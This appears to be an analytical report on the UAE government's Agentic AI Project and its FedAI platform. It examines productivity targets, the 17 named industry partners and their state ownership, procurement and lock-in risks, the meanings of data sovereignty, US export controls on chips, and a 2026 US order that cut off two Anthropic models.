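To reach 800,000, agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. The calculation assumes that the government measures its 50 per cent in working hours and that the other half of the work does not speed up. The second assumption may be too strict, since the training covers all employees and they can use AI for the other half too. But even if the converted half took no time, employees would have to do the other half five times as fast to reach a tenfold increase.

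In the same speech, Al Gergawi cited a lower figure, saying that global studies show AI can raise productivity by more than 40 per cent in some sectors. A 40 per cent gain across the federal workforce would make 80,000 employees as productive as 112,000 are now.

The government could reach a larger number by counting "capacity" differently. Processing last year's 308 million digital transactions by hand would take about 86,000 full-time employees, assuming half an hour per transaction and 1,800 hours a year per employee. If that work counts as capacity, the federal government had more than doubled its capacity before the Agentic AI Project began. Such a figure is a useful measure of how much work computers do, but it does not show that an employee gets ten times as much done.

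Demand for government services is also limited. Residents will not renew ten times as many passports just because the ministry can process them. If agents do raise productivity that much, the government will have to find other work for its employees or employ fewer of them.

### How ministries choose what to convert

In May, the Cabinet approved bundles of services for the first phase. Each bundle groups services that the same person is likely to need, such as the permits for opening a company. This raises the counting problem again, because a bundle of eight services could count as one or as eight. According to innfiinityblog, the Cabinet chose services by number of transactions, importance to individuals and investors, and technical and regulatory criteria.

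Officials discussed a longer set of criteria at the June workshop that started the 90-day sprints, according to the business news site Zawya. Some concern how often an operation occurs, how many transactions it has each year, and how many people it serves and who they are. Others concern readiness, including clear written procedures, up-to-date data and the level of automation. The rest cover the expected effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction.

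These criteria are reasonable for a first attempt, because an agent that works from clear rules and current data should make fewer mistakes, and a busy service repays the cost of building the agent. But they favour services that are already well organised, where conventional software may have delivered most of the gain. They also conflict with a target that counts services. In the invented ministry, the criteria favour the renewal with 820,000 transactions, but the ministry would reach 50 per cent fastest by converting five small services.

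The reported list also omits the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Renewing a parking permit and suspending a doctor's licence could both have clear rules and good data, but a mistake about the licence could end a career or endanger patients. The Cabinet's "regulatory criteria" may cover this, and a careful ministry would consider it anyway.

At the workshop, more than 140 officials and specialists identified ten areas of internal work, including human resources, procurement, finance, legislation, internal audit, communication and building maintenance. Maryam Al Hammadi, who leads the operations track, said her team had begun by mapping the ministries' operations and listing the AI applications they already had or were developing. The list could prevent ministries from building the same agent twice. But if listed applications from before April count towards the 50 per cent, they could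 inflate the results.

### Pledges of 75 per cent

The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court pledged in June to go beyond the 50 per cent target. Each promised to move 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions to AI agents within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Al Gergawi, who heads the ministry, and Sheikh Mansour, who chairs the court, are also the two men responsible for the project.

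This puts pressure on other ministers, whose performance the government will judge partly by how quickly they adopt AI. It is weaker evidence that 75 per cent is feasible elsewhere. Both bodies mostly coordinate, prepare decisions and write documents, so an agent can draft much of their work without making decisions such as whether to refuse someone a licence. A health ministry would take a much larger risk by promising 75 per cent.

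The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans first to assess its readiness, then train staff, run pilots and launch specialised agents at full scale. Both bodies created prizes for the three best agents that their employees build. The ministry's prize is for agents with measurable impact, so its judges will need figures on what individual agents achieve. If the ministry publishes those figures, outsiders could learn more from them than from a total of 75 per cent.

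### What the 90-day sprints produced

Each of the 50 entities had 90 days to launch one service or operation. In the three phases that Zawya describes, an entity chose the service, designed how it should work, then defined its requirements and drew up "initial execution plans". An entity could complete all three phases without having a working agent.

This probably happened in most cases, since Middle East AI News reported in September that the launches would come in the next phase. Some entities may have launched theirs early, though.

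The Cabinet had planned to review the entities' progress with AI at the Government Annual Meetings of 8 to 10 November. Two weeks later, in the posts about FedAI and Mira that Al Bayan published, Sheikh Mohammed did not say how many services had been converted or how they were counted.

Even if all 50 entities in the sprints had chosen a public service and launched it by mid-September, they would have converted only 3 per cent of the 1,633 digital services. To reach half by April 2028, they would then have to convert about 40 a month for 19 months. The pace could well rise, because FedAI is supposed to let ministries share what they build. For example, an agent that checks identity documents for one permit can probably do so for many others.

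The May framework comes closest to a counting method, but it lets the team in each entity choose its targets and indicators. One ministry could therefore count services and report 50 per cent after converting five of its ten, while another could count volume and report 82 per cent after converting only its busiest service. Each would have reached only 10 per cent by the other's measure.

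## Who the 17 partners are and what they have joined

Eleven of the 17 companies are from the UAE, five from the United States and one from Canada. Al Bayan published all the names. The government has not said what each company will supply to FedAI, so the last column of the table lists what each one sells elsewhere.

| Company | Home | Owner | Main function | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
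| G42 | UAE | Unlisted; Mubadala and Microsoft hold minority stakes | Parent group | Computing, cloud and applications, through its companies |
| Etisalat (e&) | UAE | Emirates Investment Authority (60%) and stock market investors | Computing and networks | Phone and data networks, data centres |
| du | UAE | Emirates Investment Authority (just over 50%) and others | Computing and networks | Phone and data networks, data centres |
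| Moro Hub | UAE | Dubai Electricity and Water Authority | Computing and networks | Data centres and hosting |
| Open Innovation | UAE | Unlisted | Computing and networks | Software that divides AI chips among users |
| Core42 | UAE | G42 | Cloud | Cloud for governments, access to AI models |
| Microsoft | US | Listed | Cloud | Cloud, office software, OpenAI's models |
| AWS | US | Amazon | Cloud | Cloud, models from many developers |
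| Google Cloud | US | Alphabet | Cloud | Cloud, Google's Gemini models |
| Oracle | US | Listed | Cloud | Cloud, databases, finance and staff systems |
| IBM | US | Listed | Cloud | Cloud, consulting, its own models |
| Cohere | Canada | Unlisted | Models | Language models for organisations |
| Arabic.AI | UAE | Unlisted | Models | Arabic language models |
| Inception42 | UAE | G42 | Applications | AI assistants, procurement and staff tools |
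| Presight | UAE | G42 (majority) and stock market investors | Applications | Data analysis for governments |
| SAAL | UAE | Unlisted | Applications | Data and AI software |
| EDC | UAE | 7X, the former Emirates Post Group | Applications | Digital records, identity checks |

One agent may need products from several of these companies. The agent for the invented accountancy licence could run in a du data centre, on Core42's cloud, with a Cohere model inside an application by Inception42. Or the ministry could get nearly everything from Microsoft. Six partners mainly sell cloud services and only two mainly sell models. Ministries can still choose from more than two developers' models, because cloud companies also resell models made by others.

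Arabic.AI is probably the best known of the small companies among the partners. Nour Al Hassan founded it in 2008 as a translation business called Tarjama, and it now makes its own language models. Such a model could help an agent that reads letters from the public in Arabic, though ministries would have to test it on their own documents to see whether it beats the large American models.

### Which company is EDC

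Al Bayan's list identifies one partner only by its initials, EDC. The best match is the Electronic Documents Centre, a Dubai company that has operated since 2002. In *Strategic Partnership with Quadient*, the company calls itself a "semi government company" under Emirates Post Group. That group now trades as 7X, and CBNME lists EDC in 7X's portfolio. 7X comes under the Emirates Investment Authority, the federal government's sovereign wealth fund.

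This identification rests on the initials and the company's line of work. Another EDC with a link to FedAI is Export Development Canada, a state trade finance agency whose AI portfolio includes Cohere (Hemmadi, 2026, *EDC brings its big balance sheet and contact book to the AI*). But it has no obvious software to offer Emirati ministries.

Craft's *Electronic Documents Centre* lists digital records, electronic identity verification and conversational AI among the Dubai company's services. An AI agent can't check an accountant's old qualification if the only record is on paper, so a company that scans and indexes archives could matter more to some services than a better model.

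### Who owns the Emirati companies

Four of the 17 partners are G42 and its subsidiaries Core42, Inception42 and Presight. G42 listed Presight on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in 2023 but kept a majority stake. G42 created Core42 by merging three of its businesses, including one called Inception. A company called Inception was later operating separately again, and it appears to have become Inception42 in the 2026 rebrand that Campaign Middle East covered. If so, Core42 and Inception42 were once part of the same company.

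Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, took a minority stake in G42 in 2020, according to S&P Global (2025). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists G42 and Core42 in the country's official delegation.

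State bodies control four more partners. The Emirates Investment Authority owns majority stakes in e& and du, the country's two telecoms operators, and controls EDC through 7X. Moro Hub belongs to Dubai's electricity and water utility, in which the Dubai government holds most of the shares.

Eight of the 11 Emirati partners have a state shareholder, either directly or through a parent company. It is less clear whether SAAL, Open Innovation and Arabic.AI do, because unlisted companies often don't publish their shareholders. If companies with the same main owner are counted once, the 17 partners become about 12. This slightly understates the number of separate businesses, because e& and du compete for the same customers even though one fund controls both.

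Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the Agentic AI Project, became chairman of Mubadala in 2023 and has also chaired the Emirates Investment Authority. Those two funds have direct or indirect stakes in seven of the 17 partners. Outsiders would need to see the selection rules to tell whether each company was chosen on merit. The stakes are not evidence that he influenced the choice, and the UAE has so many state-owned technology firms that any list of capable local suppliers would include several of them.

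### Ties between the partners

Microsoft has the most links to the other partners. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft and Core42 are building a cloud system for Abu Dhabi's government. Microsoft is also the main tenant of a new data centre that du is building in Dubai for AED 2 billion (about $545 million). Dubai Media Office presented the project as a way to meet demand for AI and sovereign cloud services.

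Some of the other ties are smaller or older. Oracle invested in Cohere in 2023. G42 and e& agreed in 2021 to combine their data centres under Khazna, another G42 company, though e& later sold its share. Inception's assistant for executives and officials runs on "Compass models", according to G42's *Inception launches InceptionClaw, a sovereign AI super assistant*. Compass is Core42's service for accessing AI models.

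Cloud companies everywhere invest in their customers and sell through their rivals, but these ties matter to a ministry that wants a backup. If it runs one agent on Core42 and a backup on Microsoft's cloud, its two suppliers are linked by a joint project and a shareholding, and both agents may use the same model. A backup on AWS or in a Moro Hub data centre might be more independent.

### What "partner" means

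"Partner" has no fixed meaning in government purchasing, and it could describe at least three relationships. An approved supplier has passed some kind of check, so ministries may buy from it but have not promised to. A contractor with a funded order has agreed to deliver something specific for a price, and a ministry has set aside the money. The signatory of a memorandum has stated in writing that it intends to cooperate, usually without either side being bound to buy or deliver anything.

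The public statements best support the first. TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem* quotes Sheikh Hamdan as saying that the ecosystem will give government entities access to technologies, models and platforms. Al Bayan adds that the entities will be able to look through "approved suppliers". It does not say that the 17 partners are those suppliers, though they probably are. Neither account mentions an order or a signed memorandum.

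Arabic.AI's own announcement fits this reading. According to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026), the company will "contribute its sovereign AI capabilities" and support entities that need AI for their own language, data and infrastructure. The announcement includes no product, customer or sum, and a company that had just won a large government order would normally want to say so. The headline calls Arabic.AI a "founding partner", but the release describes it more modestly as "one of 17 national and global partners in the first cohort".

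A partner is a company that the government has named as joining FedAI and that federal entities will probably be able to buy from. The government published no contracts, contract values or selection rules with the list. Some of the 17 may well have federal contracts already, for office software or phone lines, but those would not result from joining FedAI.

Abu Dhabi has more definite arrangements with some of the same companies. In March 2025 its Department of Government Enablement (2025), which runs the emirate's digital government, announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud system. According to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*, the system must be able to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. The paper also mentions AED 13 billion, which supports the emirate's wider plan to automate all its government processes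 and is not the contract price.

Abu Dhabi also uses the word "partnership" for such arrangements. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) called its February agreement with Inception a "strategic partnership". That agreement named a set of products and the two areas where they would start, procurement and human resources. Through its partnership with e&, the department had opened a government data centre by October 2025, with a backup site in Al Ain and a combined capacity of 19 megawatts (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). A partnership with an Emirati government can therefore mean anything from a name on a list to a working data centre, and the FedAI announcement by itself is closer to the former.

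### How a ministry would buy an agent

If the ministry that licenses accountants wanted an agent to check degree certificates, its team would start at FedAI's AI gateway, a single entry point for all federal entities. According to Al Bayan, the team could look up approved suppliers, available solutions, use cases and integration requirements there. These requirements are the technical conditions a product must meet to work with other government systems. For example, this agent might have to accept logins through UAE Pass.

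The use cases could save the team the most money. If the education ministry already runs an agent that verifies foreign degrees, the team might connect to it instead of buying one. Otherwise, the team would compare the listed products and choose one that meets the requirements.

The government expects FedAI to make procurement more efficient, but has not said whether a government team can order through the gateway or must still hold a tender. It also has not said whether suppliers have agreed prices in advance, whether a ministry may buy from a company outside the list, or how such a company can apply to join. Federal entities already buy through a digital platform run by the Ministry of Finance, so the gateway may be a catalogue that sends buyers there.

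Britain's G-Cloud shows how such a list can work. The British government admits cloud suppliers to a framework agreement with standard terms, and a public body that wants to buy then signs its own contract with one of them. A company can stay on G-Cloud for years without selling anything. If FedAI works the same way, the 17 partners have gained access to customers but still have to win orders. However, G-Cloud has published entry conditions and thousands of suppliers, so being on it is much weaker evidence of government favour than being one of 17.

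The "AI gateway" in the announcement sounds like a catalogue, which could not stop an employee from pasting an applicant's file into a free chatbot. The name can mislead technical readers, because in software an AI gateway is usually a program that every request to an AI model passes through, which lets the operator record, limit or block requests. Al Bayan says FedAI will offer governed access as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools, so it may include such a program.

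### Who is not on the list

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most obvious absences, since they make two of the strongest families of models. Ministries may still be able to use both, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its cloud, and AWS and Google Cloud sell access to Anthropic's Claude. The government has approved companies but has not published a list of approved models, so it is unclear whether FedAI will include them.

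OpenAI is not one of the 17 partners, but it has other ties to Abu Dhabi, so its absence does not imply a rejection. Its joint initiative with Abu Dhabi's government includes making the emirate's rules readable by AI, according to headlines that accompany Gokulan's report. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala and G42 set up, owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI may join a later group, or the federal government may find it easier to buy its models through Microsoft.

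When a ministry buys an OpenAI model through a cloud company such as Microsoft, its contract is with Microsoft. If the model starts to misread certificates after an update, the ministry complains to Microsoft, which has to take the problem to OpenAI. But the ministry also gets one bill and one set of security terms for several models, which probably makes this the better option for a small ministry.

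The Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi's state research centre, is also not on the list. It makes Falcon, the UAE's best-known family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. FedAI is to host open-weight models on government infrastructure, so ministries could use Falcon or Chinese models even though neither the institute nor any Chinese company is a partner.

Two other G42 companies that could plausibly have joined, the security company CPX and the data centre company Khazna, are also absent. The Mercedes-AMG F1 racing team names both in its profile of G42, alongside Core42 and Inception. Their absence may not matter, because G42 is itself a partner and could bring them in, but then it is unclear why three of its other companies needed separate places. Without the selection rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the government approves individual companies, whole groups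 or particular products.

### The case for a shared list

The best argument for the list is that ministries need many of the same things. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 federal entities each need an agent to check identity documents. If each built its own for AED 1 million, the total would be AED 50 million. If one built a sturdier version for AED 3 million and the other 49 each paid AED 200,000 to connect to it, the total would be AED 12.8 million. The saving would be smaller if ministries had very different documents. Al Bayan reports that FedAI's aims include lower costs and shared solutions.

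Shared checks also save work. A security review of a cloud service may take months, and there is little point in 50 entities each reviewing the same service. Middle East AI News argued in September that a single framework would let the government standardise how federal entities build and secure their agents. But entities would also share mistakes. If the common agent accepts a certain kind of forged passport, every entity that uses it will accept that forgery until somebody notices.

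A shared list could also help the government negotiate lower prices, but only if it negotiates for everyone at once rather than leaving each ministry to bargain separately. Even then, it would not be a very large customer. The federal government has 80,000 employees, fewer than many of the companies that already buy from Microsoft or AWS. Publicity gives it more leverage, since a supplier might accept a lower price to be able to advertise that a national government runs on its agents.

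### Concentration

Critics could object that the list narrows the market before ministries place any orders. A new company with a better AI agent for licensing may have no way in, and ministries in a hurry will choose companies they know. The government has partly addressed this by calling the 17 a first group and designing FedAI to accept new models. How much this helps depends on how easily a small company can join, which the government has not explained.

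The number of partners is a poor measure of competition, because orders can still go to one or two firms. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of sales. A market with a single seller scores 10,000. American merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| How the orders might divide | Index |
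|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 17 companies | 588 |
| Equal shares, with G42's four companies counted as one | 1,003 |
| 40% each for the G42 group and Microsoft, the rest shared equally | 3,233 |

Just counting G42's companies as one raises the index by 70 per cent, though the market would still look competitive. In the last case it would be very concentrated, even with the same 17 partners. Microsoft also owns part of G42, so the index would somewhat understate the concentration in that case. To calculate the real figure, outsiders would need to know how much each ministry pays each company.

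Some concentration would be reasonable, because running sensitive agents in two or three well-tested data centres may be safer than spreading them over ten, and large suppliers can afford better security staff. But an outage at a supplier that hosts half the agents would stop all of those agents.

### Lock-in

A customer is locked in when changing supplier costs so much that it stays even if a rival is cheaper or better. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* carries a headline about an IBM study that identified lock-in as the next AI risk for companies in the UAE. The risk is real, though IBM has an interest in warning about it because it sells products meant to work with several suppliers' models.

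Suppose a supplier charges the licensing ministry AED 2 million a year to run its agent, and a rival offers the same service for AED 1.6 million. To switch, the ministry would have to rebuild the connections to its register, test the new agent on old applications and retrain its staff, which would cost AED 1.5 million in all. It would save only AED 1.2 million in fees over a three-year contract, so it is better off staying. The first supplier could therefore charge up to AED 500,000 a year more than its rival without losing the ministry as a customer.

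The model may be the easiest part to replace, because many models accept requests in similar formats and a ministry can try two of them on the same hundred applications in an afternoon. The harder parts are the instructions, permissions and connections that a ministry has built up in one company's software, and the records of what its agent did. FedAI's integration requirements could help if they oblige suppliers to use common formats and to hand over those records when a contract ends. Keeping their own test cases would also help ministries check a new agent without the old supplier's cooperation.

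FedAI could create a different kind of lock-in, to the platform itself. If every federal agent relies on it for hosting, models and monitoring, a ministry that finds it slow or expensive will have no alternative. That is more tolerable than depending on a private company, since ministers can order the platform's managers to improve it. Depending on foreign suppliers is a further problem because their governments can restrict what they sell.

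### The state as owner and buyer

When a federal ministry buys from a state-owned partner, the government is on both sides of the sale. One defence of this is that the money stays with the state. If a ministry overpays e& by AED 10 million, about AED 6 million of the extra profit, before tax, belongs to the federal wealth fund that owns 60 per cent of the company. The defence is weaker for other partners. None of the extra profit at Moro Hub or Core42 returns to the federal budget. At Moro Hub it goes mostly to Dubai, and at Core42 it goes to G42's shareholders, who include an Abu Dhabi fund and Microsoft.

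The greater harm would come from choosing a worse product. An official may hesitate to turn down a company whose chairman is the president's brother, even if nobody asks for a favour. If the ministry chose a weaker agent as a result, it would have that agent for years, and accountants would wait longer for their licences regardless of who received the profit.

The government still has good reasons to buy from state-owned companies. They are unlikely to leave the country, they already run much of its infrastructure, and ministers can demand things of them that a foreign supplier might refuse. Inception42 has also worked for Abu Dhabi's government, which gives it experience that most newcomers lack.

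That work could cause a conflict of interest, though. Inception's products for Abu Dhabi include AI for procurement. If a federal ministry used it to compare bids from Core42 and AWS, one G42 company's tool would help evaluate another G42 company's bid against a competitor's. The ministry could guard against bias by hiding the bidders' names from the tool and having officials score a sample of bids without it. It could also publish the winner and the price so that losing bidders could check the result.

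## What makes a government AI platform sovereign

The government calls FedAI sovereign, but a state can own a data centre without controlling the agents that run there. The chips may be American, a foreign company's engineers may maintain the machines, and the AI model may run elsewhere.

### FedAI as published

The government has published FedAI's purpose but not its technical design. Al Bayan describes a single national platform on which federal entities develop, approve and run agents. The Arabic word rendered here as "approve", *i'timad*, can also mean adoption, and the official English text in Aletihad (2026) uses "adopt". Approval would require someone to check the accountancy licence agent before it goes live, while adoption might let the ministry start using it without that check.

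FedAI also offers "sovereign hosting" of open-weight models, which the platform's operators can run on machines in the UAE without the developer's help. Al Bayan reports that ministries will be able to use the best global models in a "sovereign environment". Those could include closed models, whose developers don't release the files, but the government has not explained how using a closed model would be sovereign.

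With FedAI's governed access, officials could log in with their work accounts and use a model their ministry has chosen. They would no longer need free chatbots, which can leave copies of residents' files with companies that have no contract with the ministry. This would be an improvement even if the model ran abroad. But if the model is slow or gives poor answers, officials may keep using free chatbots on their phones.

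Government entities can share the agents they build without sharing data. If the health ministry copies the education ministry's agent for checking degrees, the copy needs access to nurses' certificates but not to students' records.

FedAI is one of at least two sovereign AI platforms in the UAE. In May, Open Innovation AI (2026) announced a UAE Sovereign AI Platform with the telecoms company e& and the UAE Cybersecurity Council. It serves defence, national security, critical infrastructure and classified government work. FedAI may therefore never have to hold the state's most secret files, though tax returns and medical records are also sensitive.

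### Five meanings of "sovereign"

*Building a Sovereign Agentic Workforce*, from FedAI partner Open Innovation AI, defines sovereign infrastructure as infrastructure in which everything from the chips to the monitoring software operates inside the country and under national control. The company sells software for this, so a strict definition is in its commercial interest. NVIDIA uses the term more loosely, for Abu Dhabi government systems that combine its chips with Oracle's cloud. According to Aletihad, Al Gergawi called the Agentic AI Project a "national, sovereign, and strategic undertaking" in May, probably to describe an ambition rather than a technical property.

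It helps to separate five questions, which can have different answers for the same agent.

The data's location is the easiest part of sovereignty to check. The accountant's letter from her employer is in the UAE if the disks that hold it are there. People often forget to ask where the backups and logs are stored.

Whoever holds the encryption keys to a ministry's letter controls who can read it. If the ministry keeps the keys on its own equipment, it can store the letter on a foreign company's disks without letting the company read it. If the company keeps the keys, encryption protects the letter from a thief who steals the disk but not from the company.

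It matters who operates the servers, because an engineer who installs updates can often read what is in a server's memory or change what the server does. That engineer may be working from another country.

A supplier can be subject to the laws of countries other than the one where its machines are. An American company with a data centre in Dubai has to obey courts in both the United States and the UAE.

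Sovereignty also depends on who can cut off the models or the chips. A foreign government that can't read any of a ministry's files may still be able to stop the ministry's agent by ordering the developer to withdraw the model or by banning the sale of new chips.

A state can give up one of these and keep others. Estonia stores backups of important state records in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that protects the site much as international law protects an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. The UAE has a reason to consider a similar arrangement. It supported the American war against Iran, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), and a backup abroad would survive an attack on a data centre at home.

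### One letter, two designs

Suppose the licensing agent has to work out from the employer's letter whether the accountant has three years of experience. It could use an open-weight model in a state data centre or a closed model through an American cloud.

With the open-weight model, the agent's software fetches the letter from the ministry's disks and decrypts it with a key from the ministry's key server. The software sends the text to a machine in the same building, which runs a model that the operators downloaded months ago. The model returns the employment dates, and the software searches the register and writes a log. Neither the letter nor the log has to leave the building, and the model's developer never learns of the request.

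With the closed model, the agent's software can still run in the state data centre, but it sends the text over an encrypted connection to the cloud company, which must decrypt it for the model to read. If the model runs in the company's UAE data centre, the text stays in the country. But cloud companies do not offer every model in every country, and some services send requests to whichever country has spare chips unless the customer rules that out. The company may also keep a copy of the text for a few weeks to check for misuse.

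| Question | Open-weight model, state data centre | Closed model, American cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | In the UAE | In the UAE only if the model runs there and the contract keeps requests there |
| Who holds the keys? | The ministry | The ministry for stored files, but the company can normally read what it sends to the model |
| Who operates the machines? | The state or its contractor | The American company |
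| Whose law binds the supplier? | Mainly UAE law, if the contractor is Emirati | UAE and US law |
| Who can cut it off? | Nobody can recall the model, but the US can restrict new chips | The developer, the cloud company or the US government |

The open-weight design secures more only if the ministry sets it up properly. If a foreign contractor managed the state data centre from abroad, and the encryption keys were on the same server as the files, the design would do little more than keep the data in the country.

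Confidential computing can strengthen the cloud design. A special processor keeps the data in its memory encrypted and proves to the ministry's key server which software it is running. The key server releases the key only if the proof is correct. If this works as designed, the cloud company's engineers cannot read the letter even while the model is processing it. The ministry then has to trust the maker of the processor, which is probably American as well.

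The ministry could also compromise between the two designs by running a supplier's model in the state data centre. Cohere installs its models on customers' own machines, and Google sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini without an internet connection. Both are FedAI partners. The letter would not leave the data centre, and the supplier could not switch off the model remotely if the installation had no outside connection. The ministry would still need the supplier for new versions and for a licence to keep using the model. This is probably the best choice for sensitive work that the open-weight models do badly.

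### 90 per cent on government infrastructure

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November calls for secure government infrastructure to host at least 90 per cent of all agentic models and systems, Gokulan reported. This is the closest the programme comes to a measurable promise of sovereignty. The target covers the machines but does not specify who holds the encryption keys, who operates the machines or which country's law applies. It is unclear whether a cloud that Microsoft runs solely for the government would count.

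The target also counts models and systems, regardless of how much work each one does. Suppose the federal government has 100 agents. Ninety run in state data centres and handle 1,000 cases a year each, and ten use an American cloud and handle 100,000 each. The government would meet its target, but 92 per cent of cases would go through the American cloud.

In the cloud design, the licensing agent's software runs in the state data centre, but its model runs elsewhere. If the agent is counted as a single system, it is arguably on government infrastructure, though the strictest reading would require the model to be there too.

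Leaving 10 per cent outside the sovereign platform is reasonable if that is the least sensitive work. An agent that translates press releases, for example, can run almost anywhere. A rule based on the sensitivity of the data and the harm from an outage would protect residents better than a percentage.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority would be the natural body to write such a rule. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* lists standards for data access and cybersecurity among the authority's tasks. But the authority's chairman, Al Olama, would then be setting the standard for his own platform.

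### American courts and data in the UAE

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland, and the case went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the matter in 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if it stores the data abroad.

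AWS, Microsoft and Oracle all have data centres in the UAE, but an American court could still order them to hand over the accountant's letter. In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

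The CLOUD Act has limits. American investigators need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can challenge in court. The Act also creates no duty to decrypt data. If the ministry holds the only key and the cloud company just stores the accountant's file, the company can hand over only scrambled text.

This defence is weaker when the cloud company also runs the model, because the company has to read the letter. The risk then depends largely on what the company keeps. If its contract forbids keeping copies, it will have little to hand over if a court order arrives a month later. American intelligence agencies have separate legal powers, but they are much more likely to care about diplomatic messages than about an accountant's employment history.

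An Emirati supplier is safer in this respect, but not entirely safe, because American courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. The rules on chips may soon expose G42 and Core42 to American law much more than doing business there would.

### Chips and the April 2027 deadline

Large AI models need specialised chips, and the best come from American companies such as Nvidia. On 10 July 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its export controls for the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the US and its commitment to prevent the misuse of American technology. Semafor reported that no other state in the Middle East had this status.

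The change is narrower for chips than for many other goods. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), advanced chips can enter the UAE without a licence only if every final recipient and every end user there is on an approved list. The list contains the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

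A ministry can therefore buy chips for its own data centre without a licence. But e& and du are not on the list, even though a federal fund owns most of both. If du bought chips to run the ministry's agents, it would apparently need a licence, because du would be the recipient even though the ministry would use them. Companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

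The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, only weeks after Mira is due to open to the public, unless the two have become US companies by then. If they become American, they can keep buying chips freely, but American courts will find it much easier to order them to produce data. If they remain Emirati, they avoid that added legal exposure but may need a licence for each new delivery of chips. Core42's choice will also affect any ministry that hosts its agents there.

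This may matter less depending on the details. For example, an Emirati subsidiary could keep signing the contracts with ministries. But an American court could still order an American parent company to produce any data it controls.

American policy has also changed quickly. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025) reported that the first US licences for advanced Nvidia chips for the UAE, approved that year, excluded G42. By July 2026, G42 no longer needed a licence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* attributes the change partly to the UAE's support in the Iran war, and suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped. If access depends this much on relations between the two governments, a later US president could withdraw it.

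If the state lost access to new chips, its computing capacity would shrink slowly, because most installed chips would keep working. If it had 1,000 chips, 5 per cent failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have about 857 after three years. Expansion would be a bigger problem, because a programme that is supposed to grow from a handful of agents to half of government operations will probably need many more chips each year.

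### Nineteen days without two models

A government can cut off a closed model much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

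In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented". By 27 June the administration had partly lifted the ban and was controlling which companies could use the models, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, according to Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*.

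A ministry in Abu Dhabi would have been affected no matter where its data was stored or who held the keys. If the invented ministry with a million transactions a year had depended on Fable 5 through AWS for all of them, about 52,000 would have come due in those 19 days. If the ministry had already tested its agent on another model, it might have switched over in an afternoon. Otherwise, officials would have had to process the cases by hand or let them wait.

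The episode can also be read as reassuring. Foreign Policy In Focus argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to keep up the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A cut-off that hurts American companies and sends their customers to competitors also harms Washington. But even a temporary cut-off could prevent a resident from renewing a passport that expires in its second week.

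The US administration has a framework for the most advanced AI models but has not published it, so it is unclear how the US will treat future models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Those would include the UAE's federal ministries, so FedAI's American partners may not yet know which future models they can offer them.

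### What independence costs

An open-weight model in a state data centre would have kept working through all of this, but the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap probably does not matter for finding two dates in a letter, but it matters more for long tasks because an agent can make a mistake at each step.

Suppose the closed model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the open-weight model 98 per cent. If a case takes ten steps and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the closed model gets about 90 cases in 100 entirely right and the open-weight model about 82, so nearly twice as many of the open-weight model's cases contain an error. The ministry can measure its own gap by running both models on the same past applications.

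The gap is also only a delay. If a ministry takes six months to prepare an agent, the open-weight model available at the end may match the closed one it tested at the start. Closed models will have improved by then, but the ministry only needs a model good enough to handle licences, and the best one on the market may be far better than that.

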